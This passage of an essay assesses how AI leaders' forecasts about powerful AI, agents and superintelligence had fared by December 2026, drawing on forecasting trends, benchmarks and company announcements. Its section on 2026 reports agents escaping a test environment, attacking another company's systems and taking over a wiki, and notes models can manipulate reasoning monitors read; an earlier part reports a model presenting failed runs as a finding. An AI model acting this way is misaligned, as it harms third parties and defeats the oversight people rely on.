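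- In most scientific fields, it could do nearly all the research work at any one company or laboratory that people can do remotely.
- It could do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take on perhaps a quarter or more of that work in the United States.

He would count the prediction as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these three things by the start of July 2027. The rule is generous because AI would have to fail at all three, and the deadline is generous because he would normally take "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year.

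Greenblatt expects AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer, because Anthropic never said it would release powerful AI by early 2027, and a company could meet the deadline with a system it kept to itself. Even so, he thinks strong evidence would become public fairly soon.

Anthropic hadn't given a probability either, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%. His own estimate was about 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the deadline, the result will favour his view by a factor of about 1.9, because he gave that outcome a 94% chance and assumed Anthropic gave it 50%. If it does arrive, the result will favour Anthropic's view by a factor of more than 8. A missed deadline would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement, and Greenblatt warns against reading too much into a single failed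 prediction. He does think the people who made the prediction should then admit it was wrong.

Despite his 6% estimate, he considered powerful AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and he thought society was badly underprepared for it. He also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

### Why he thought early 2027 unlikely

Greenblatt relied mainly on METR's time horizon for AI models. To measure it, METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length had been growing exponentially for years. If that trend continued, models at the end of 2026 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 3 hours.

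A sixteen-hour time horizon falls far short of doing all of a company's engineering, and Greenblatt thought even this figure overstated the models' abilities. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real engineering is messier. He guessed that a model's time horizon on tasks inside an AI company was about half of what METR measured. METR also compares models with good software engineers rather than the best research engineers. AI would have to beat the best at their hardest work before it could replace them.

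Greenblatt thought AI might eventually speed up AI research and bend the trend upwards, but that this would start too late for 2027. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because it also depends on other things. A major new method could also break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs of that size come about once a decade in AI, so it would be a coincidence if one arrived in the next year.

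He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. In the eighteen months to late 2025, AI had gone from barely being able to do any software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it, so another eighteen months of such progress might be enough to automate the job. The trend was also short, and researchers might have picked it out partly because it looked neat. For these reasons he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

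But powerful AI requires more than automated engineering. Greenblatt thought it might take another one to four years to get from there to a system that could do almost any intellectual work. Even if AI companies had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he would have bet against powerful AI by early 2027.

One reader of the post objected from the opposite direction, arguing that the trend wouldn't continue on its own. It had come from separate techniques, such as training models to reason at length, and the reader thought these seemed to be running out. The reader expected progress to level off by the end of 2025 unless someone invented a new architecture. It's a fair point that a trend can last only as long as whatever drives it, but progress didn't level off by then.

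### Checkpoints for 2026

Waiting until July 2027 to judge Anthropic's forecast would leave governments no time to prepare if it turned out to be right. Greenblatt could find only one forecast for an earlier date, Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code. He thought this was a poor measure of how much useful work AI does, so he wrote his own forecasts for the period before July 2027.

He started from AI 2027, a scenario by other forecasters in which AI research accelerates as AI takes it over. He estimated that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario gives for June 2025, 27 months before powerful AI appears in it. Anthropic's date was only 17 months away, so he compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length.

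| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
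| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress about three or four times slower than this. His forecast for December 2026 roughly matched the table's row for March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long.

The table shows how much faster than the trend progress would have to be. Greenblatt's figures for METR's tasks imply that the time horizon doubles about every six months. To get from 1.5 hours in October 2025 to two working weeks (80 hours) in June 2026, it would have to double about every six weeks.

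METR's four-hour estimate for Opus 4.5, which Amodei cited in January 2026, was almost exactly on Greenblatt's trend. Greenblatt's starting point of 1.5 hours inside an AI company corresponds to 3 hours on METR's tasks. At one doubling every six months, 3 hours in October becomes a little over 4 by January. Two more doublings would give the 16 hours he predicted for the end of the year. To meet the March checkpoint, the time horizon would have had to quadruple in about two months.

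Amodei's account of how people were working fits the faster timeline better. In "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Greenblatt's description of March 2026 had included engineers writing very little code by hand, which he personally hadn't expected until about December. Amodei also reported that Opus 4.5 had done better than any human applicant on a test Anthropic often gives performance engineers.

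These observations are compatible with the METR figure. An interview test is short and easy to check, the kind of task on which Greenblatt expected AI to be strongest. An engineer who no longer types code may still spend the day deciding what to build, checking the result and fixing what went wrong. Amodei now points out in a footnote that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which also includes testing and managing computing resources. This distinction would have been more useful in March 2025, when he predicted how much code AI would write.

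By September, the checkpoints called for AI that could usually finish many months of engineering. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month and said other models had played a significant role in supervising its training, a first for the company, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. This is a step towards automated AI research, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers were working five times as fast. OpenAI said Astra could lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return. Each is a whole piece of professional work, but none would take a person many months.

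Fried also reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Amodei's definition includes proving unsolved theorems, but Greenblatt's test covers only automating research and office work. AI could become superb at mathematics and still be unable to run a laboratory's research programme for a month. Amodei could then cite the part of his definition that AI had met, and Greenblatt a part that it had not. The test works only if both sides accept it in advance, and Greenblatt had to assume that Anthropic would.

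The checkpoints have a similar weakness. Anthropic hadn't agreed to them, so it could miss every one and reply that it had expected a late jump. Greenblatt wrote that even if AI in June 2026 matched the table, he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 only from 6% to about 15%. He would change his longer forecasts more, giving a 50% chance of powerful AI by the start of 2031.

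### Amodei's new estimate

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026, and Fortune (2026) led its account of the timing with his shortest estimate, that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. Amodei introduced this estimate with "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", as though it had not changed, but that essay was fifteen months old and its earliest date was 2026. One to two years from January 2026 is January 2027 to January 2028, so his earliest date had become about a year later while the estimated wait stayed roughly the same.

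His confidence is harder to compare because he gave no probabilities. A year earlier he had called 2026–2027 the most likely time for powerful AI. Now he saw "a decent chance" of it within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. If "most likely" meant more than 50%, then "a decent chance" by January 2028 sounds slightly less confident. If it meant only that those two years were more likely than any other pair, he may not have changed his mind.

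Amodei writes in a footnote that he has gained "increasing confidence" that AI will surpass people across the board. He could be surer that powerful AI is coming and still expect it slightly later. But where he discusses timing, he doesn't mention that the earliest year has changed, or that Anthropic had told the public to expect powerful AI by early 2027.

He gives reasons for expecting it soon, which he had mostly left out in 2024. One is that AI has improved smoothly for a decade as companies have added computing power and training tasks. He argues that if this continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. The other is that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next models. He thinks AI may be one to two years from building its next generation by itself.

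Greenblatt also extrapolates an exponential trend, so he and Amodei mainly disagree about how far along the curve powerful AI is and how soon AI's help with research will steepen it. If the time horizon reached 16 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every six months, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, around the middle of 2030, which is arguably still "a few years" from January 2026. The trend therefore supports Amodei's longer estimate reasonably well, but his shorter one depends on a strong feedback loop.

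His evidence for the loop is mostly what he has seen inside Anthropic. He writes that after watching the last five years and seeing the models due in the next few months, he "can feel the pace of progress". He has better information than almost anyone outside the company, but he gives no measurement of the speed-up in the essay. Greenblatt cites a modest 2025 estimate by Anthropic's employees that Claude made them 20–40% faster, even though it was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

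In another footnote, Amodei says that even if powerful AI is technically one to two years away, many of its effects on society may take a few years longer. An economy that looked normal in 2028 therefore wouldn't show that he was wrong. Checking his date would require testing the AI systems, so he needs a resolution rule like Greenblatt's.

### OpenAI's targets for automated research

Altman moved in a different direction. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" in February 2025 and later that year said it wasn't a helpful one. In October 2025, when someone on a livestream asked when AGI would arrive, he instead gave a schedule for automating research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI aimed to have AI that worked like a research intern within a year and a fully independent AI researcher by 2028. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*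 gives the target months as September 2026 and March 2028.

These dates are clearly easier to check than "a few thousand days" because they include months, and an automated researcher is a more definite idea than superintelligence. OpenAI could have made them easier still to check by saying which projects an intern should be able to finish and how often. Interns vary widely, and a system might write excellent code but be unable to notice that an experiment was pointless.

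A target also differs somewhat from a forecast. A company may set a target that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious deadline makes people work faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the dates as internal goals that the company had decided to share to be transparent. He added, in remarks that Greenblatt quotes, that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt couldn't tell how much confidence OpenAI was expressing, and thought that most of his arguments against Anthropic's date also applied to OpenAI's.

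Even so, readers can use the targets to compare the two companies. In Greenblatt's timeline for Anthropic, AI could do the job of a junior research engineer, with some management, in September 2026, which is close to OpenAI's intern in both ability and date. But full automation of AI research came only five months later in his timeline, compared with eighteen months in OpenAI's. In January 2026, Amodei estimated that AI might build its successors by itself within one to two years, which falls between the two timelines.

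Altman has given other dates since "The Gentle Singularity", some of which commit him to more than others. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there weren't extraordinarily capable models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". This is one of his most confident statements, but the prediction may be very easy to meet, since AlphaFold could already predict the shapes of proteins in a way that no person can. Tech Newsday reports that he also suggested that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Checking this would require first deciding how to add up intellectual capacity.

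### Altman returns to AGI

Altman soon went back to using the term AGI. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", according to Techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*. A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, though probably not a big one.

Altman's two statements imply very different timelines. If OpenAI has basically built AGI, then AGI is here or about to arrive, whereas nobody can say how long it will take if many medium-sized breakthroughs are still needed. Neither statement can be checked without knowing which definition of AGI Altman had in mind.

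In September 2026, Fried reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had already reached AGI. Brockman thought people might come to see Astra as the model that marked its arrival, but he left that for users to decide. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A date for AGI can't be right or wrong if AGI is a spiritual concept.

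Brockman mentioned that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore announce AGI without the consequences that Altman's February 2025 footnote had guarded against. This may help explain why the company's leaders had begun to use the word more freely, although neither man gave it as his reason.

Altman said he had moved away from the term "AGI" because people mean too many different things by it. That was a good reason to set dates for an automated researcher instead, but the same ambiguity applies to his claim to Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI.

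## How had the dated claims turned out by December 2026?

By early December 2026, Altman's forecast that systems with novel insights would arrive that year had clearly come true. His forecast that AI agents would change what companies produce in 2025 looks closer to wrong than right, though it was too vague to judge for certain. Powerful AI as Amodei defined it hadn't visibly arrived, although AI fitted parts of his definition very well. The forecasts about robots and superintelligence weren't due yet.

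The last two claims in the table don't come from the essays. They have firmer deadlines than most of the essay claims, and people often cite them when judging the two companies' forecasts.

| Claim | Wording | Due | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents at work (Altman, "Reflections") | They "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Companies were using agents, but the best one could complete only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects | Disputed |
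| Systems with novel insights (Altman, "The Gentle Singularity") | "will likely" arrive | End of 2026 | AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem | Met |
| Robots that do real-world tasks (Altman, "The Gentle Singularity") | "may" arrive | End of 2027 | AI models direct some robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories | Open |
| Powerful AI (Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace") | "could come as early as 2026" | No latest date | Outstanding mathematics, but no model met Epoch AI's staff standard on any task | Open |
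| Superintelligence (Altman, "The Intelligence Age") | "a few thousand days", possibly longer | Roughly 2030–2038 | About 800 days have passed | Open |
| *Spoken remark:* AI writes 90% of code (Amodei, March 2025) | Within six months | September 2025 | AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026 | Missed |
| *Company target:* an automated research intern (OpenAI, October 2025) | A goal, with no stated probability | September 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had succeeded, by its own measurements | Disputed |

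The table leaves out Amodei's forecasts about medicine and poor countries because their timelines start when powerful AI arrives. Slow drug trials in 2026 therefore don't count against them.

### Agents in 2025

Agents joined the workforce in 2025, at least in the sense that programmers used them every day. It is harder to say whether they materially changed what companies produced.

The best evidence that AI agents raised companies' output is how much customers paid for AI. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, whose median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion, almost five times its level a year earlier. Customers evidently valued what they were buying, but much of the money was for chatbots rather than agents, and an AI company's revenue doesn't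 measure how much more its customers produced.

Agents' results on direct tests were less impressive. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. When researchers released the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later put the figure at 15.8%.

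OpenAI's records are perhaps the strongest evidence against the claim. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its typical researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. If agents hadn't yet transformed work at a company that makes them, they are unlikely to have changed the output of many other companies in 2025. Anthropic may have been an exception, since AI was doing most of its programming by January.

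Altman had written only that this "may" happen, so he wasn't strictly wrong. Arguably, the agents came on time and their effect on output came later, starting inside the AI companies.

### Novel insights in 2026

AI did far more than Altman's forecast of "novel insights" required, since a slightly faster algorithm might have satisfied it. In January 2026, Amodei wrote only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved mathematical problems. In September, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Formal validation could take several years. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable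 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's newest public model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Almost nobody had expected this so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

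Altman's forecast was right on any fair reading. He predicted insights, not whole research programmes, and a problem that has defeated specialists for decades usually needs at least one new idea. Thinking of a question worth asking may take more originality than proving a conjecture, and AI does seem to be weaker at choosing what to study. Altman gave no argument for the year, so his success is better evidence that he knew what OpenAI was building than that his general reasoning about AI was sound.

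### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, but he didn't say whose code. If he meant all the software in the world, he was wrong by a wide margin, since even the typical researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents three months after the deadline.

If he meant Anthropic's code, he was much closer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. That was ten months after his remark, and the share may have reached 90% earlier, so he was at most about four months late.

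The narrow reading is generous to him, because someone who hears "90% of code" will probably think of programmers in general. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If it is a share of lines, a page of routine code counts for more than a single line that fixes a serious fault.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

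According to the announcement, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so a researcher who keeps four agents busy for a little over six hours each uses 3.1 agent-workdays. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the agents as producing more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, so eight hours stuck on a bug count as much as eight hours that produce a discovery.

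Other figures in the announcement are more informative. Agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. One support team had stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers still came. OpenAI warned that overall research was probably speeding up less than these measures suggested, because tasks agents can't do become the new bottlenecks.

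The agents also needed a lot of supervision. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they presumably needed even more on the multi-day tasks mentioned in its definition. Researchers delegated very little high-level planning to the agents.

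Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result, and that nobody outside the company can check its work. This is a good reason not to treat the announcement as an independent finding, but not a reason to think it false. OpenAI published several figures that weaken its own case, and its definition is close to the ordinary meaning of an intern, someone who does assigned tasks under supervision.

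Some support comes from outside the company. Reviewers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released that month, and after extensive use judged it a fully capable AI engineer. But engineering is only part of research, and Gear Live suggests a better test, which is whether OpenAI starts releasing better models faster than it used to.

### How much of "powerful AI" had arrived?

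By December 2026, AI could solve mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but it couldn't do the ordinary work of a small research organisation to that organisation's standards. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that none of a newer set of six models met the employee standard on any task.

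In the October round, the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements that AI meets may also be the easier ones.

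One mistake shows that the models lacked the judgment to question a suspicious result. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. A competent junior researcher might make the same setup error, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

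Two features of the test make "none on any task" sound worse than it is. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are partly a selection of what AI can't yet do. Some requirements also concern Epoch AI's house style, and a Nobel Prize winner might fail those too. Even so, failing to match ordinary employees is strong evidence that powerful AI hadn't arrived, because Amodei requires it to work with more skill than the most capable humans.

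Amodei listed several properties of powerful AI, and existing systems were much closer to some of them than to others.

**Intelligence.** AI is now arguably better than a top mathematician at proving theorems, one of Amodei's examples. He also requires it to surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing. Solving open problems in mathematics and physics is weak evidence about those fields, where answers are harder to check. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", and "jagged" fairly describes such uneven abilities.

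**Use of a computer.** Existing models can use nearly every channel open to a remote worker, such as the screen, the keyboard and the internet, but not yet with the skill Amodei asks for. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model had scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

AI can now often work alone for hours, but there is little evidence that it can do so for weeks, as Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires. His definition allows the AI to ask clarifying questions, so human intervention doesn't always count as a failure. But OpenAI says its agents need significant steering, which suggests that people correct them and don't just answer their questions.

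**Control of equipment.** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that AI models were increasingly commanding robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories, according to Kahn. AI models therefore control equipment to some extent, but his statement doesn't show how well they run experiments.

**Number and speed.** Amodei's forecast of millions of copies seems likely to hold. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This is an upper limit that assumes the agents run on cheap models, so it isn't an estimate of the number of geniuses. By 2024, models already worked at the speed Amodei describes.

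Amodei hoped that copies of a model would work together, and they can clearly divide up a job. OpenAI's researchers often run four or more agents at once, and some of those agents start others to help. Several of the safety incidents of 2026 also involved groups of agents acting together.

Existing AI came closest to Amodei's definition of powerful AI in number of instances, speed and access to tools, and fell furthest short in breadth and reliability. Reliability matters a great deal for his larger forecast, because a million AI instances doing research would speed up science much less if each needed a supervisor.

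Amodei gave no latest date, so none of this proves him wrong. But in his January 2025 essay he called 2026–2027 the most likely time, and about half of that period had passed with no sign of a "country of geniuses". Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 had only months left to come true, even by the generous deadline of July 2027 that Ryan Greenblatt proposed.

### Robots and superintelligence

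Altman's forecast about robots has another year to come true. Pachocki's remark suggests that AI was already directing some useful physical work in 2026. If that is enough, the forecast came true early. If Altman meant a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and clean the kitchen, the forecast remains open. It is unclear from the essay which he meant.

About 800 days had passed since Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, or 40% of the wait if he meant two thousand. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. This suggests that he considers superintelligence close, but it isn't evidence that he is right. Few people outside OpenAI would have predicted AI's mathematical results in 2026, so it would be rash to rule out his earliest dates.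 But those results don't establish that AI will soon surpass people at everything else.

### Why the scorers disagree

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a better estimate.

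AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less favorable. The website records prominent predictions about AI and marks them as hits or misses. By 15 August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, four of them as misses. The misses included Amodei's remark about code, Altman's forecast about agents, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only hit was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

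The two scorers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true four months late as a miss, while Todd considers it slightly optimistic. For example, on the narrow reading, Amodei's remark about code came true after at most ten months, well within Todd's range of six to 18 months.

They also looked at different forecasts. The Ledger covers "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than average. Its early results also over-represent predictions of fast progress, because those come due first. Musk's forecast failed as soon as 2025 ended, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away was still pending. The Ledger doesn't include the AI researchers whose median guess for a major mathematical breakthrough was 2054. If the September result holds up, that guess was far too late.

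The rules for judging a forecast can matter as much as the choice of forecasts. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. The Ledger marked the forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists. Two AI models independently checked the Ledger's verdict and agreed with it, which helps confirm that the Ledger applied its rule correctly, but not that the rule was a good test of Hinton's claim.

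Altman's forecast about agents has the same problem. He did not say in advance how to score it, so each scorer has to choose a test. The forecast would be a hit if the test is whether companies used agents in 2025, but probably a miss if the test is whether agents changed companies' output.

Todd's method has its own bias. Many of his examples are benchmarks, which suit forecasting because they give a definite score. But AI companies try hard to raise those scores, so progress may be faster on benchmarks than in ordinary work. His rule of thumb also doesn't fit every leader equally well, since Musk's prediction still hadn't clearly come true almost a year after its deadline.

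#### What the LEAP panel expected

Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, in August 2025. The panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts, which are much easier to check than anything in the essays.

| Measure | What most forecasters expected | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Less than Todd did | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
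| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's figure | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |

On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI had scored more than twice what Todd forecast a year before the forecast date, even though his forecast was well above average. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% is the same size on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%, so when progress is steady on that scale, low scores can climb surprisingly fast.

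Some forecasters did better. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed had a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research, and slightly too optimistic about one of software engineering. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so people with such views don't always overestimate short-term progress. But the group forecast only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

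Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, however, may have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by this point. Progress exceeded expectations most on tests and least in the wider economy, which matches Epoch AI's finding that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended work.

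In arguing against Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI, Greenblatt had expected AI to reach the three-hour figure at the end of 2026 if the existing trend continued. AI was about eight months ahead of that trend, but still far behind the schedule Anthropic's forecast required, on which AI would usually complete many months of engineering by September.

If Todd's rule of thumb held for longer forecasts, Amodei's January 2026 estimate that powerful AI might be one to two years away would become one to six years, or 2027 to early 2032. This is speculative, because Todd derived the rule from near-term claims, and small errors have more time to grow in longer forecasts. But adjusting a leader's date this way seems more sensible than accepting it unchanged or ignoring it.

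### How uneventful was 2026?

Altman's statement that he hoped humanity would pass "uneventfully" through superintelligence wasn't a forecast, so it can't be counted as a missed one. It does express his view that the change would be smooth enough to manage, and events in 2026 counted against that view.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. By early September it had also emerged that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. Kahn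 reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose the takeover.

Altman could say that these events support his case for gradual progress. The problems appeared before AI was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI stopped, tightened its controls and carried on, which is roughly how he said society would learn to live with AI. But people can't learn from mistakes they don't know about, so the undisclosed incident counts against that argument.

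The pauses also slowed AI development less than they might seem to. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power OpenAI used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. OpenAI said its researchers' shift to other models made up for about 85% of that fall. A pause on one model may therefore do little to slow a company unless it also covers the work researchers switch to.

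Pachocki was less optimistic than Altman had been the year before. He wrote in September that OpenAI was becoming less able to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or do without it. In remarks that Kahn quotes, he warned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

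## What are the essays for besides forecasting, and does that weaken them?

The essays also promote products, argue for government policies, and help attract investors and staff. These uses are a good reason to distrust a date given without an argument, but they don't show that the date is wrong. Forecasters with no AI to sell have also expected progress too soon, and many independent experts have expected it too late.

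### Forecasts that resemble product plans

In "Reflections", Altman wrote that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, then a research agent in February and a coding agent in May. In "The Gentle Singularity", he expected systems with novel insights in 2026, and OpenAI later set September 2026 as the target for its automated research intern. The company had begun hiring for a robotics team months before he gave 2027 as a possible date for useful robots.

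Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" in that essay and says the AI industry is building "a brain for the world" that will be "extremely personalized". Two months earlier, OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a user's past conversations. A chief executive who expected agents in 2025 would normally build them, so a match between his forecasts and his plans isn't suspicious in itself.

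Two later essays make the link between forecast and product easier to see. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg predicts that glasses that see and hear what their wearer does will become people's "primary computing devices". Meta sells such glasses with Ray-Ban, and their sales more than tripled in the first half of the year, according to Madhyamam Online's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI personal superintelligence*. Zuckerberg also expects people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", which is what Meta's apps, such as Facebook and Instagram, are for.

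Zuckerberg contrasts this with unnamed rivals who, he says, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He gives no date for superintelligence but says the rest of the decade will probably determine what people use it for. He also prepares readers for a possible change in Meta's business. He writes that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source", which Nolan (2025) took as a sign that the company might stop releasing some of its models for anyone to download.

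Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on 6 November 2025. He wants controllable AI that mostly specialises in particular problems, and he would rather discuss its purpose than endlessly debate its timing. His first example is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one. His division makes Copilot, which, according to TelecomTalk, Microsoft promotes as an assistant that remembers "not just what you said, but who you are".

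Suleyman also expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years. His evidence is Microsoft's own diagnostic system, which he says solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best doctors. His other forecast is cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040, which Microsoft doesn't sell, although its data centres need a lot of electricity.

Zuckerberg may praise glasses because Meta sells them, or Meta may sell them because he has long believed in them, so the match between his forecast and Meta's products doesn't show which came first. Comparing the companies is more informative. Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman were all describing the effects of roughly the same technology, yet each thought people would want the kind of AI that his own company was well placed to provide. They may all be sincere, but the parts of each forecast that favour one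 company over another warrant caution.

### The case for chips, power and export controls

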